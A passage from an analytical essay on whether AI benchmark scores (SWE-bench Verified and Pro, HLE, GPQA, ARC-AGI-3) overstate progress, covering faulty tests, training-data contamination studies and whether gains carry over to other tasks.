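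In 49 of these tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One is pylint-4551, from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that Pylint's diagram-drawing program, pyreverse, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests load by name but the user's report never mentions. A model could make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail, because the tests crash without a function of that name.

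In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In sympy-18199, a user reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic missed one of the solutions. The human programmer fixed that and two other reported problems in the same pull request. The tests cover all three, but the model sees only one of the reports. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault they had read about but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other kinds of faults.

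The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect most of the faults. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above Brand and Denain's 10% and could be an underestimate because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, so leniency is not an obvious explanation for their lower figure. It is more likely that six engineers and a second team noticed faults that two researchers missed. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes 5% to 10%.

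A check by METR seems to contradict OpenAI. METR asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 31 AI-written patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one task (3.7%).

But OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether it had rejected one. An unfair test doesn't change the result for a patch that is wrong anyway, and the models METR studied, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, may often have written wrong patches. The maintainers also judged more than whether a patch worked, because they could reject it for poor style. They approved only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted. A working patch with clumsy code could therefore fail both the tests and the review, and METR would not count it as wrongly rejected.

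METR's sample was also small. It had one case in 27, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The sample covered only three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. It left out Pylint and SymPy, where OpenAI found its two main examples, and Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark. METR's result is good evidence that most failures by models up to late 2025 were real failures, but it is weaker evidence about the tasks that the best models still fail, because a larger share of those probably have faulty tests.

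### OpenAI's change of advice

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. It cited the benchmark's faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training. It suggested SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer coding tasks built in much the same way from the history of software projects.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest in auditing these benchmarks because it competes on them, and a model from its rival Anthropic held the record when OpenAI withdrew. But OpenAI published details of several faulty tasks, which anyone can check, and it soon examined the benchmark it had recommended just as closely.

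OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that second audit in July 2026. It covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The real share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

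Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified. Some tests required unstated details, and some instructions left out a requirement. Other instructions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. But the audit also found tests that were too easy to pass because they checked only part of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents named it in 4.1%.

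OpenAI traces these problems to the source of the tasks. Programmers on a shared project often settle details in long discussions, and they write tests for the change they have just made, not every change that would have solved the problem. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. It also notes that better models make faults easier to find, since they can run the code and inspect far more tasks than people could.

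### Scores above the ceiling

If 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, 418 are sound. If nobody could pass a faulty task, the ceiling would be

418 / 500 = 83.6%

but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which is 485 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 485 − 418 = 67 of the 82 faulty ones. The table repeats this calculation for each estimate of the number of faulty tasks. The top score for SWE-bench Pro is the one OpenAI gave in its audit.

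| Benchmark | Estimate | Faulty tasks | Ceiling if none can be passed | Top score | Faulty tasks passed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2025, low | 25 of 500 | 95.0% | 97.0% | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2025, high | 50 of 500 | 90.0% | 97.0% | 35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 97.0% | 67 |
| SWE-bench Pro | July 2026, AI agents | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |
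| SWE-bench Pro | July 2026, engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |

One possible explanation is that a fault may make a task very hard without making it impossible. A good programmer might guess the name `get_annotation`, for instance, since the tests load it together with a function called `get_visibility`. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have passed some of them occasionally. Another is that a thorough model might fix related bugs it noticed while reading the code, and so pass tests for problems it hadn't been told about.

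The auditors may also have been too quick to call a task faulty. The evaluators may have used corrected versions of some tasks, since the benchmark's developers have fixed technical problems over the years. The models may have reproduced human solutions from their training data. Several of these could be true at once, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

Tests that are too easy are another partial explanation for SWE-bench Pro. The engineers' 9.4% is about 69 tasks. Even if the best model passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks that were broken in some other way.

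HLE scores have not yet reached a comparable limit. If 15.4% of the questions are faulty, as the organisers estimate, the ceiling would be about 85%. If 26% are faulty, as the results of Zhai and colleagues imply, it would be about 74%, plus a few points because models matched the original answers on up to a fifth of the faulty questions. The 689 uncertain items could lower the ceiling further, but they can't all be faulty, because then only about 46% of the exam would be sound, and Claude Mythos 5 has scored 59% without tools. HLE may therefore saturate between 70% and 85%, and a forecaster who waits for 95% could miss it.

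### How errors affect the evidence on timelines

Wrong answer keys and unfair tests make models that score below the ceiling look less capable than they are. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, it appeared to fail about a fifth of the tasks. If the ceiling was really 83.6%, the model could already have been solving nearly all of the sound ones. OpenAI began its audit after noticing that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That slowdown may have reflected the limits of the test, so a forecaster could have been wrong to take it as a sign that AI progress was stalling.

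Errors of this kind affect the apparent speed of progress less than they affect the scores themselves. In the HLE-Verified results, corrections left the seven models in almost the same order, and the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 20.5 points to 19.2. A trend line through the original scores would have been too low by about eight or nine points, but its slope would have been nearly right.

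The last few points on these benchmarks mean very little, because to gain them a model has to agree with a wrong answer or meet an unstated requirement, and being a better scientist or programmer may not help with either. The rise on SWE-bench Verified from about 84% to 97% is therefore poor evidence for a shorter timeline unless someone can show how the models passed the faulty tasks. For the same reason, a model staying at 95% on GPQA Diamond does not support a longer timeline.

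Tests that accept bad work inflate scores at every level of the scale. Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran all of a project's tests and found that some AI-written patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but broken other parts of the project. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Correcting only the unfair tests would therefore raise the coding scores too far.

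## How much of the climb is contamination?

A model that has memorized the programmers' fix for a bug can pass a test that requires an unstated function name, because the fix includes that name. Contamination may therefore help explain how models scored above the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies for SWE-bench Verified. It could also raise scores on tasks with fair tests, where a pass would not look suspicious. Its share of the climb depends on how many points it added and whether that number grew over time.

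### How models come across the answers

The simplest form of contamination is training on the solutions. GitHub shows each issue alongside the pull request that fixed it, and Brand and Denain point out that anyone can download collections of both. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so the fixes had been online for years before developers trained today's models. A model that recalls a fix gets credit for a task it might not be able to do, so its score can overstate its ability even at tasks of that kind.

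A model may instead have learned from the material around a task, such as later versions of the code, release notes and tutorials. This case is harder to judge. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also finds bugs faster there than in unfamiliar code, and a model that knows Django is useful to anyone who works on it. But most companies' code is private, so a model will probably do worse on it than on the benchmark. Release notes can also give away part of an answer, for example by naming the new parameter that a hidden test checks for.

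Developers can also train on thousands of tasks made to resemble the benchmark, such as old bug fixes from other projects with the same kind of hidden tests. A model trained this way gets better at fixing bugs reported on GitHub, and it should do as well on new ones. Its score is misleading only as a measure of broader ability.

Finally, a model with web access may find the answer during the test. Evaluators can largely prevent this on SWE-bench Verified by isolating the model, as Epoch AI does. The risk matters more on the version of HLE with tools, where copying an answer can look like honest research, but copied answers presumably account for only part of the five to eight points that tools added to the Claude Mythos models' scores.

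### What OpenAI's probe found

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the Django issue description does not ask for. The model wrote in its chain of thought that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This information is in Django's release notes but not in the task.

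OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get details from the other model. GPT-5 could rephrase its prompts, change the model's instructions or write the opening words of its reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI also reviewed the published examples by hand.

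All three models recalled details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that programmers had added to Django's login code when given the task number and part of a sentence about that code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and the lines of code below it that the fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames, including its line numbers, from only a task number. A good model might have worked out the login fix from the hint, which nearly states the solution, but it couldn't have deduced the wording of a comment or the line numbers.

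The probe proves that models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how many points this added. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it does not estimate the effect on scores or report what share of the tasks each model recalled. The 31 near-impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark, give a rough sense of scale. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, exposure added at least six points to its score. But it may have solved some by a lucky guess, and memory may have helped it on other tasks too.

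*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks that models recalled. Human experts revealed each issue to a model gradually, from general to specific, and checked its replies for details that were not in the prompt. Every model tested showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which general familiarity with the project could explain.

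### Remembering the project or the task

One way to separate memory from skill is to ask a question that a model should rarely be able to answer by skill alone. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59% for mostly newer issues from the same projects and about 55% for issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas.

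Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison without those issues. o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, against 50% on newer issues from the same projects and 47% on other projects. The gap could partly be because some projects' files are easier to guess, since projects differ in size and in how clearly programmers name their files. But that explains the drop on newer issues less well, because they come from the same projects.

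Liang and colleagues also removed whole functions from a file and asked models to write them again. They measured what share of five-token runs (tokens are words or pieces of words) matched the human version. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. If the high overlap on Verified came only from general familiarity with these projects, the overlap on the newer issues should have been closer to it. The pattern suggests that the model had memorized the older code itself.

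In a third experiment, models received only the code before a changed passage and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 4 the highest. This result is harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on other benchmarks, and because many of the changes are short. Brand and Denain found that repairs rated as taking under 15 minutes change five lines on average, and a model might predict one or two such lines without having seen them.

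Models' behavior on the tasks is also consistent with familiarity with the code. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88%. However, most of the fixes change a single file, and 27% of the issues identify that file with a path or import statement, so a skilled programmer would often go straight to it too.

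Remembering a task doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, because the model might have solved it anyway. To find out how many points exposure adds, researchers have to compare scores on tasks the model has seen with scores on tasks it hasn't.

### Disguised projects and new issues

Chen and colleagues made familiar tasks less recognisable. Their software rewords the issue and renames the project's files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reorders the code within files and rewrites the code near the fault without changing what it does. The model works on the disguised project, and the software translates the model's changes back so that the original tests can grade them.

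Every model did worse on the disguised projects, as the table shows. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its larger drop in score does not apply to the whole benchmark.

| Model | Unfamiliar version | Original score | New score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | disguised | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | disguised | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
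| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | disguised | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | disguised, 300 most exposed tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 newer issues | 46.8% | 17.3% | 29.5 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the scores of the three models tested on the whole benchmark by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 2.0 points and didn't lower the other two.

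But the new names may also be harder to understand. A reader can guess from `QuerySet`, but not from `LedgerSuite`, that the class deals with database queries. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini, taken from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, though not very strongly. The disguise had lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by 24%, and the same proportional drop on the newer issues would have been only four or five tasks. The disguise also lowered the model's score by 4.6 points on questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, either because memory had helped there too or because the new names made the questions harder.

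Tests that disguise the problems may also underestimate the effect of memory, because a model could recognise a bug from its description and remember how the programmers solved it, even when every name has changed.

Models that explored more lost fewer points when the projects were disguised. DeepSeek's model took about 46 actions per task on the original projects and 100 on the disguised ones, and its score fell by six points. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 actions to 20, and its score fell by 11 points. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch. So familiarity helps partly by getting the model to the answer sooner, which matters less when it has plenty of time.

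The largest gap in the table, 29.5 points, is between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues. Part of it probably reflects difficulty, because OpenAI's developers had screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, and most of its repairs are short. Exposure would account for more than half of GPT-5.4-mini's score only if the two sets were equally hard. The disguise, which removes much of the familiarity without changing the bug, lowered the same model's score by less than half as much. Brand and Denain cite a result that shows how misleading comparisons between older and newer issues can be. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, a model did better on issues from after its training cutoff than on older ones. The sample was small, and the later issues may have been easier.

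### Tasks whose fix has disappeared from the code

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked for unfamiliar tasks within SWE-bench Verified itself. They reasoned that AI developers usually train on recent copies of public projects, so a model has probably seen a fix that is still in the code at its training cutoff. It is less likely to have seen one that the project's programmers had removed or rewritten by then.

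They first checked whether a model had seen a project at all. They gave it the beginning of a code fragment that recurs in that project, and counted a hit if the model supplied the rare word that came next. If a model got 8% of such words right for projects it had never seen, the chance of six or more hits in 20 attempts would be only about 0.4%, so six hits would be good evidence of exposure. By this test, every closed model they examined had seen the projects in the benchmark.

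They then compared each fix with the last version of the code before the model's cutoff. They tested this step on open models whose training data is public. Among SWE-bench Verified tasks from projects in that data, the method detected 98% of the exposed fixes and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 123 leaderboard entries submitted by October 2025. When they left out the exposed tasks, the scores of the top ten entries fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. Seven of the ten used Claude 4 models, and their scores fell by 8% to 11%. For an entry that solves 75% of the tasks, a relative fall of 8% to 11.8% is about six to nine percentage points.

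The loss exceeded 20% on repairs rated at one to four hours and was under 10% on shorter ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder. That is plausible, but the one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, and probably no more than about 20 of them count as unexposed, so a few tasks could produce much of the difference.

The method also has biases in both directions. Code that programmers keep rewriting may be more complicated, so the unexposed tasks could be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A model may also have seen a fix that has since been removed, either in an older copy of the project or on the pull request's page, which would inflate even the score on the supposedly unexposed tasks.

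The change in this loss over time matters more for the climb. Wu and colleagues found that the relative loss shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. If a 2023 model solved 25% of the tasks and a 2025 model solved 75%, the correction would lower their scores to about 14% and 71%, and the climb between them would grow from 50 points to 57. On these figures, contamination inflated the early scores more than the later ones, which made progress look slightly smaller than it was.

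This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that newer Claude models reproduced more of the human code, because a strong model can remember more solutions and need them less. The gap also has to shrink as models approach a perfect score, because they then solve nearly all the unfamiliar tasks too. The data end in October 2025, so they don't cover the jump from 79% to 97% in 2026.

### Private test sets and the study of 60 benchmarks

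If models reached the top of benchmarks mainly by learning the answers, benchmarks with unpublished questions should stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues tested this in their study of 60 benchmarks, which include GPQA, HLE and SWE-bench. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, and computed a saturation index:

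index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the leading scores are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are far apart. On Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, the best and fifth-best scores are 1.5 points apart. With Akhtar and colleagues' deliberately large standard error of 8.4 points, *R* is 0.18 and the index is 0.97.

They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. For 14 of these, it was at least 0.9. The labels depend on how they compute the standard error. If they had used the full number of questions, as the usual formula does, GPQA's index would be 0.64, which counts as moderate. Only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label under that change, although the overall ranking stayed much the same.

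Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public benchmarks and the eight private ones. This counts against the idea that copied answers are the main cause of saturation, because a model can't have memorised questions that nobody published. Better models would saturate both kinds of benchmark, but so would training on similar tasks, since developers can learn what kinds of questions a private test contains without seeing the questions themselves. The study also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated and that older ones tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age was weak.

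With only eight private benchmarks, however, the comparison could detect only a large effect. If half of them were saturated, the 95% margin on that share would be about 35 points either way. Private questions may also leak, because an evaluator who tests a closed model has to send them to the company that runs it. A bigger problem is that the index measures how close the leading models are to one another, not how good they are. If exposure added ten points to every leading model's score, the gaps between them would stay the same and the index would barely change. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much contamination inflated any one benchmark.

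### How many points to subtract

Contamination appears to have inflated SWE-bench Verified scores by roughly 4 to 11 points for models up to early 2026. The low end comes from Wu and colleagues' figure for 2025, and the high end comes from the disguised projects. Attributing the whole gap on newer issues to contamination would give about 30 points, but that assumes the newer issues are no harder than the benchmark's.

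None of these estimates covers Claude Opus 5. Its score is about 13 points above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies, so memorization could account for about 13 points if it explained every faulty task the model passed. It might also have helped on sound tasks. Without those 13 points, about 50 of the 64 points gained since GPT-4o's 33.2% would remain, and GPT-4o's score was probably inflated too. The rise during 2026 is much less certain, because 13 points would be most of the 18 gained between February and July.

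The experiments above did not test GPQA, so they give no range for it. Exposure can hardly explain the early scores, since GPQA appeared only three months before Claude 3 Opus scored 47%. It also does not easily explain the gains from extended reasoning, such as Grok 4 Fast's 23 points, because a model that had memorised the right letter would not need to reason first. The rise from 77% to 95% after o1 is the most open to doubt. Reordering the options would be a direct check, because a model that had memorised "C" would answer wrongly once the correct answer moved to "A".

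HLE's wrong answers provide an indirect check, because a model that had memorised the official answers should repeat the mistakes. On the questions that the HLE-Verified team changed, Gemini 3 Pro matched the original answer only about 19% of the time, compared with about 48% on the rest. Suppose it had memorised 19% of all the answers. It would then have solved

(48 − 19) / (100 − 19) ≈ 36%

of the remaining unchanged questions by itself, and memory would have added about 12 points to its score on the unchanged questions. The true figure is probably lower, because some changes affected only the wording and left a correct answer in place. It could be higher if the model remembered wrong answers but reasoned its way out of them. A range of 0 to 12 points is therefore reasonable for models of late 2025, but it may not hold for Claude Mythos 5 and other later models, whose developers had more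 time to come across the questions.

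## Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Most of the rise in scores remains after correcting for contamination, so models have improved at the kinds of task in these benchmarks. People who forecast AGI from the scores also assume that models have improved at many other tasks. The fewer kinds of task the three benchmarks cover, the bigger that assumption is.

### What the three benchmarks cover

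SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of programming. Its tasks come from 12 Python projects, with nearly half from Django and more than 80% from the five largest. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and a few concern the move from Python 2 to Python 3, which most programmers finished long ago.

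The tasks are also short. OpenAI's developers estimated that about 90% of them would take less than an hour. Those estimates may be too low, since when METR had engineers do four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, two took more than an hour. But the human fixes for tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour change only 14 lines on average. The selection rules favoured small tasks because they required pull requests that also change a project's tests, and these tend to fix isolated bugs.

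Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That is a useful ability, but programmers also have to design new systems.

GPQA covers only three sciences and HLE covers a very wide range of subjects, but both require only short answers that are easy to check. A model could get full marks on both without designing an experiment or defending a conclusion at length.

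### One number for many benchmarks

Researchers can test whether models have improved more widely by checking whether those that do well on these benchmarks also do well on others. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI links the tests through models that have taken more than one. If the same models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second is harder. Epoch AI can then compare a model that took only the second test with one that took only the first. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve with a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. A model with capability *C* has an expected score of

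1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so it should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Difficulty here means difficulty for AI models, so a test that people find trivial can count as hard.

The best ECI value has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without extended reasoning. Steady progress on the index can produce a sudden rise on one benchmark. If *a* is 0.3, a gain of 14 points can lift a score from 11% to 89%. The quick saturation of a single test is therefore weak evidence that overall AI progress has sped up.

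### Why scores rise together

One number can summarize many tests only if the tests rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI measures this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor, meaning an unobserved quantity that would explain why the scores are correlated, accounted for 75% of the variation.

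These correlations could reflect a general ability, but they could also arise because the models were released at different times. Children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Similarly, newer models would outscore older ones on every test even if AI companies had improved each skill separately.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of release date from benchmark scores. The study used 12 benchmarks, including GPQA and HLE, and the 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. Some configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score predicted by release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. But the remaining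 share is large, which suggests that among models of the same age, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on the others.

Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, including GDPval. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its score on the one being predicted. Release date and model scale alone accounted for 46%, so much of the predictive power may come from newer models being better at everything. Each prediction also used the other three work-like benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests such as GPQA and HLE would predict scores on these four by themselves.

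A forecaster also can't use a common factor to judge abilities that none of the tests measures. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Models' scores could share a strong common factor even if the models lacked something AGI needs.

### One ability or many

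Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

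After removing the common factor, which accounted for about half of the variation in its data, Epoch AI found only one other pattern that was distinguishable from noise, and it was borderline significant. Some models were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

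Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums companies spend on training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one ability determined performance on every task. But it concedes that such training might also improve performance on other tasks.

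The mathematics gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of the mathematics level their general ECI predicts, while Claude's lead in software engineering remains. Anthropic may have trained harder on mathematics, or gains from coding may have carried over late, but an outsider can't tell which.

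The distinction matters for timelines because in a deep world models should also get better at jobs that nobody has trained them for, while in a contingent world somebody has to pay for each improvement. Progress in a contingent world could still be fast and broad while investment lasts, but it would be slowest on work for which companies can't easily collect training material.

### The rise on SWE-bench Pro

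A new benchmark is a partial check on whether gains on the old one carried over. When SWE-bench Pro came out in September 2025, the top models already scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI found that GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 23.1% on the new benchmark's public tasks. Most of the success on the older test had not carried over to these longer tasks. OpenAI reports that the top score was 80.3% eight months later, although OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

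Part of that rise came from differences in how the tests were run. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 36.3% in runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, so looser limits may explain 13 of the 57 points. The score-tracking page Wombatech lists the 80.3% as Claude Fable 5's score with Anthropic's own scaffold, and gives 59.1% as the best score on Scale AI's standard leaderboard in June 2026.

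Scores on private code are more informative. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a public set of tasks from 11 open-source projects, a held-out set from 12 more, and a commercial set from 18 private codebases owned by start-ups. Models are very unlikely to have memorised the start-ups' code. The table compares scores on the public and commercial sets. The launch scores come from Scale AI, and those for the public set differ slightly from the ones given above. The latest scores come from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

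| Model | Date | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | launch | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | launch | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | autumn 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% |

The best score on the commercial set nearly tripled. Meta's Muse Spark scored 84% as high on private code as on public code, compared with 65% and 78% for the two earlier models. Looser limits probably helped on both sets, but a gain this large on unpublished code is good evidence that models have become better at changing software they haven't seen. The gain doesn't show that they improved at other kinds of work, because practice on thousands of similar coding tasks would raise both scores.

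### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is very different from the three benchmarks. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions (Chollet, 2026). The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games need no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified, so a high coding score did not guarantee success at these games. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

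The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and it scored 99.9%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the low scores in the spring may have come from models losing track of what they had learned during a game. But a change of harness can't explain Astra's 62.7%, because Astra got that score under the same restriction as the spring models.

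With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, since a model might need far more trial and error.

This all-or-nothing pattern could make scores rise very steeply. If general capability grew by 14 ECI points a year, the climb on SWE-bench Pro would imply a steepness of about 0.28 in Epoch AI's formula. The climb on ARC-AGI-3 would imply more than 0.8, about three times as much. ARC-AGI-3 scores may rise that steeply with general capability, or developers may have trained their models on similar games.

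### General ability or training for the test

Someone who expects AGI soon can point out that the same models that saturated GPQA went on to master games without instructions. A sceptic can reply that AI companies start working on a benchmark as soon as it becomes famous. ARC Prize publishes demonstration games, and a company could create thousands more and train on them. Astra was scored on unpublished games, so it probably didn't memorise the solutions, but it could have practised on similar games.

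Developers can also design software for the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. It uses a general model, but its builders added a component that writes a working simulation of each game and tests it against what has happened so far. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation. This objection applies more to the 99.9% than to the 62.7%, which was measured using the same harness for every company.

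Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by designing an unusual kind of task, keeping it secret, and testing several generations of models on it. If the gains came from general ability, scores should rise with the ECI from one generation to the next. If they came from training for the test, scores should stay nearly flat until the researchers published the format, and then jump.

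The record on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like the second pattern, because models that were improving on other tasks scored below 1% until after the test's release. But general ability could produce the same record if scores on the test rise sharply around a certain level of ability and models happened to reach that level that summer. Giving Astra a new set of games with a different interface and different kinds of rule, without further training, would check this directly. A score near 60% would support general ability, and a score below 10% would suggest training for ARC-AGI-3.

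Epoch AI has proposed a similar check and sees two problems with it. Outsiders don't know what the companies train on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so the published examples probably exaggerate how often gains fail to carry over. Some evaluators are trying to reduce the reward for training towards published tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September, it also gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming".

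### Tests that the best models still fail

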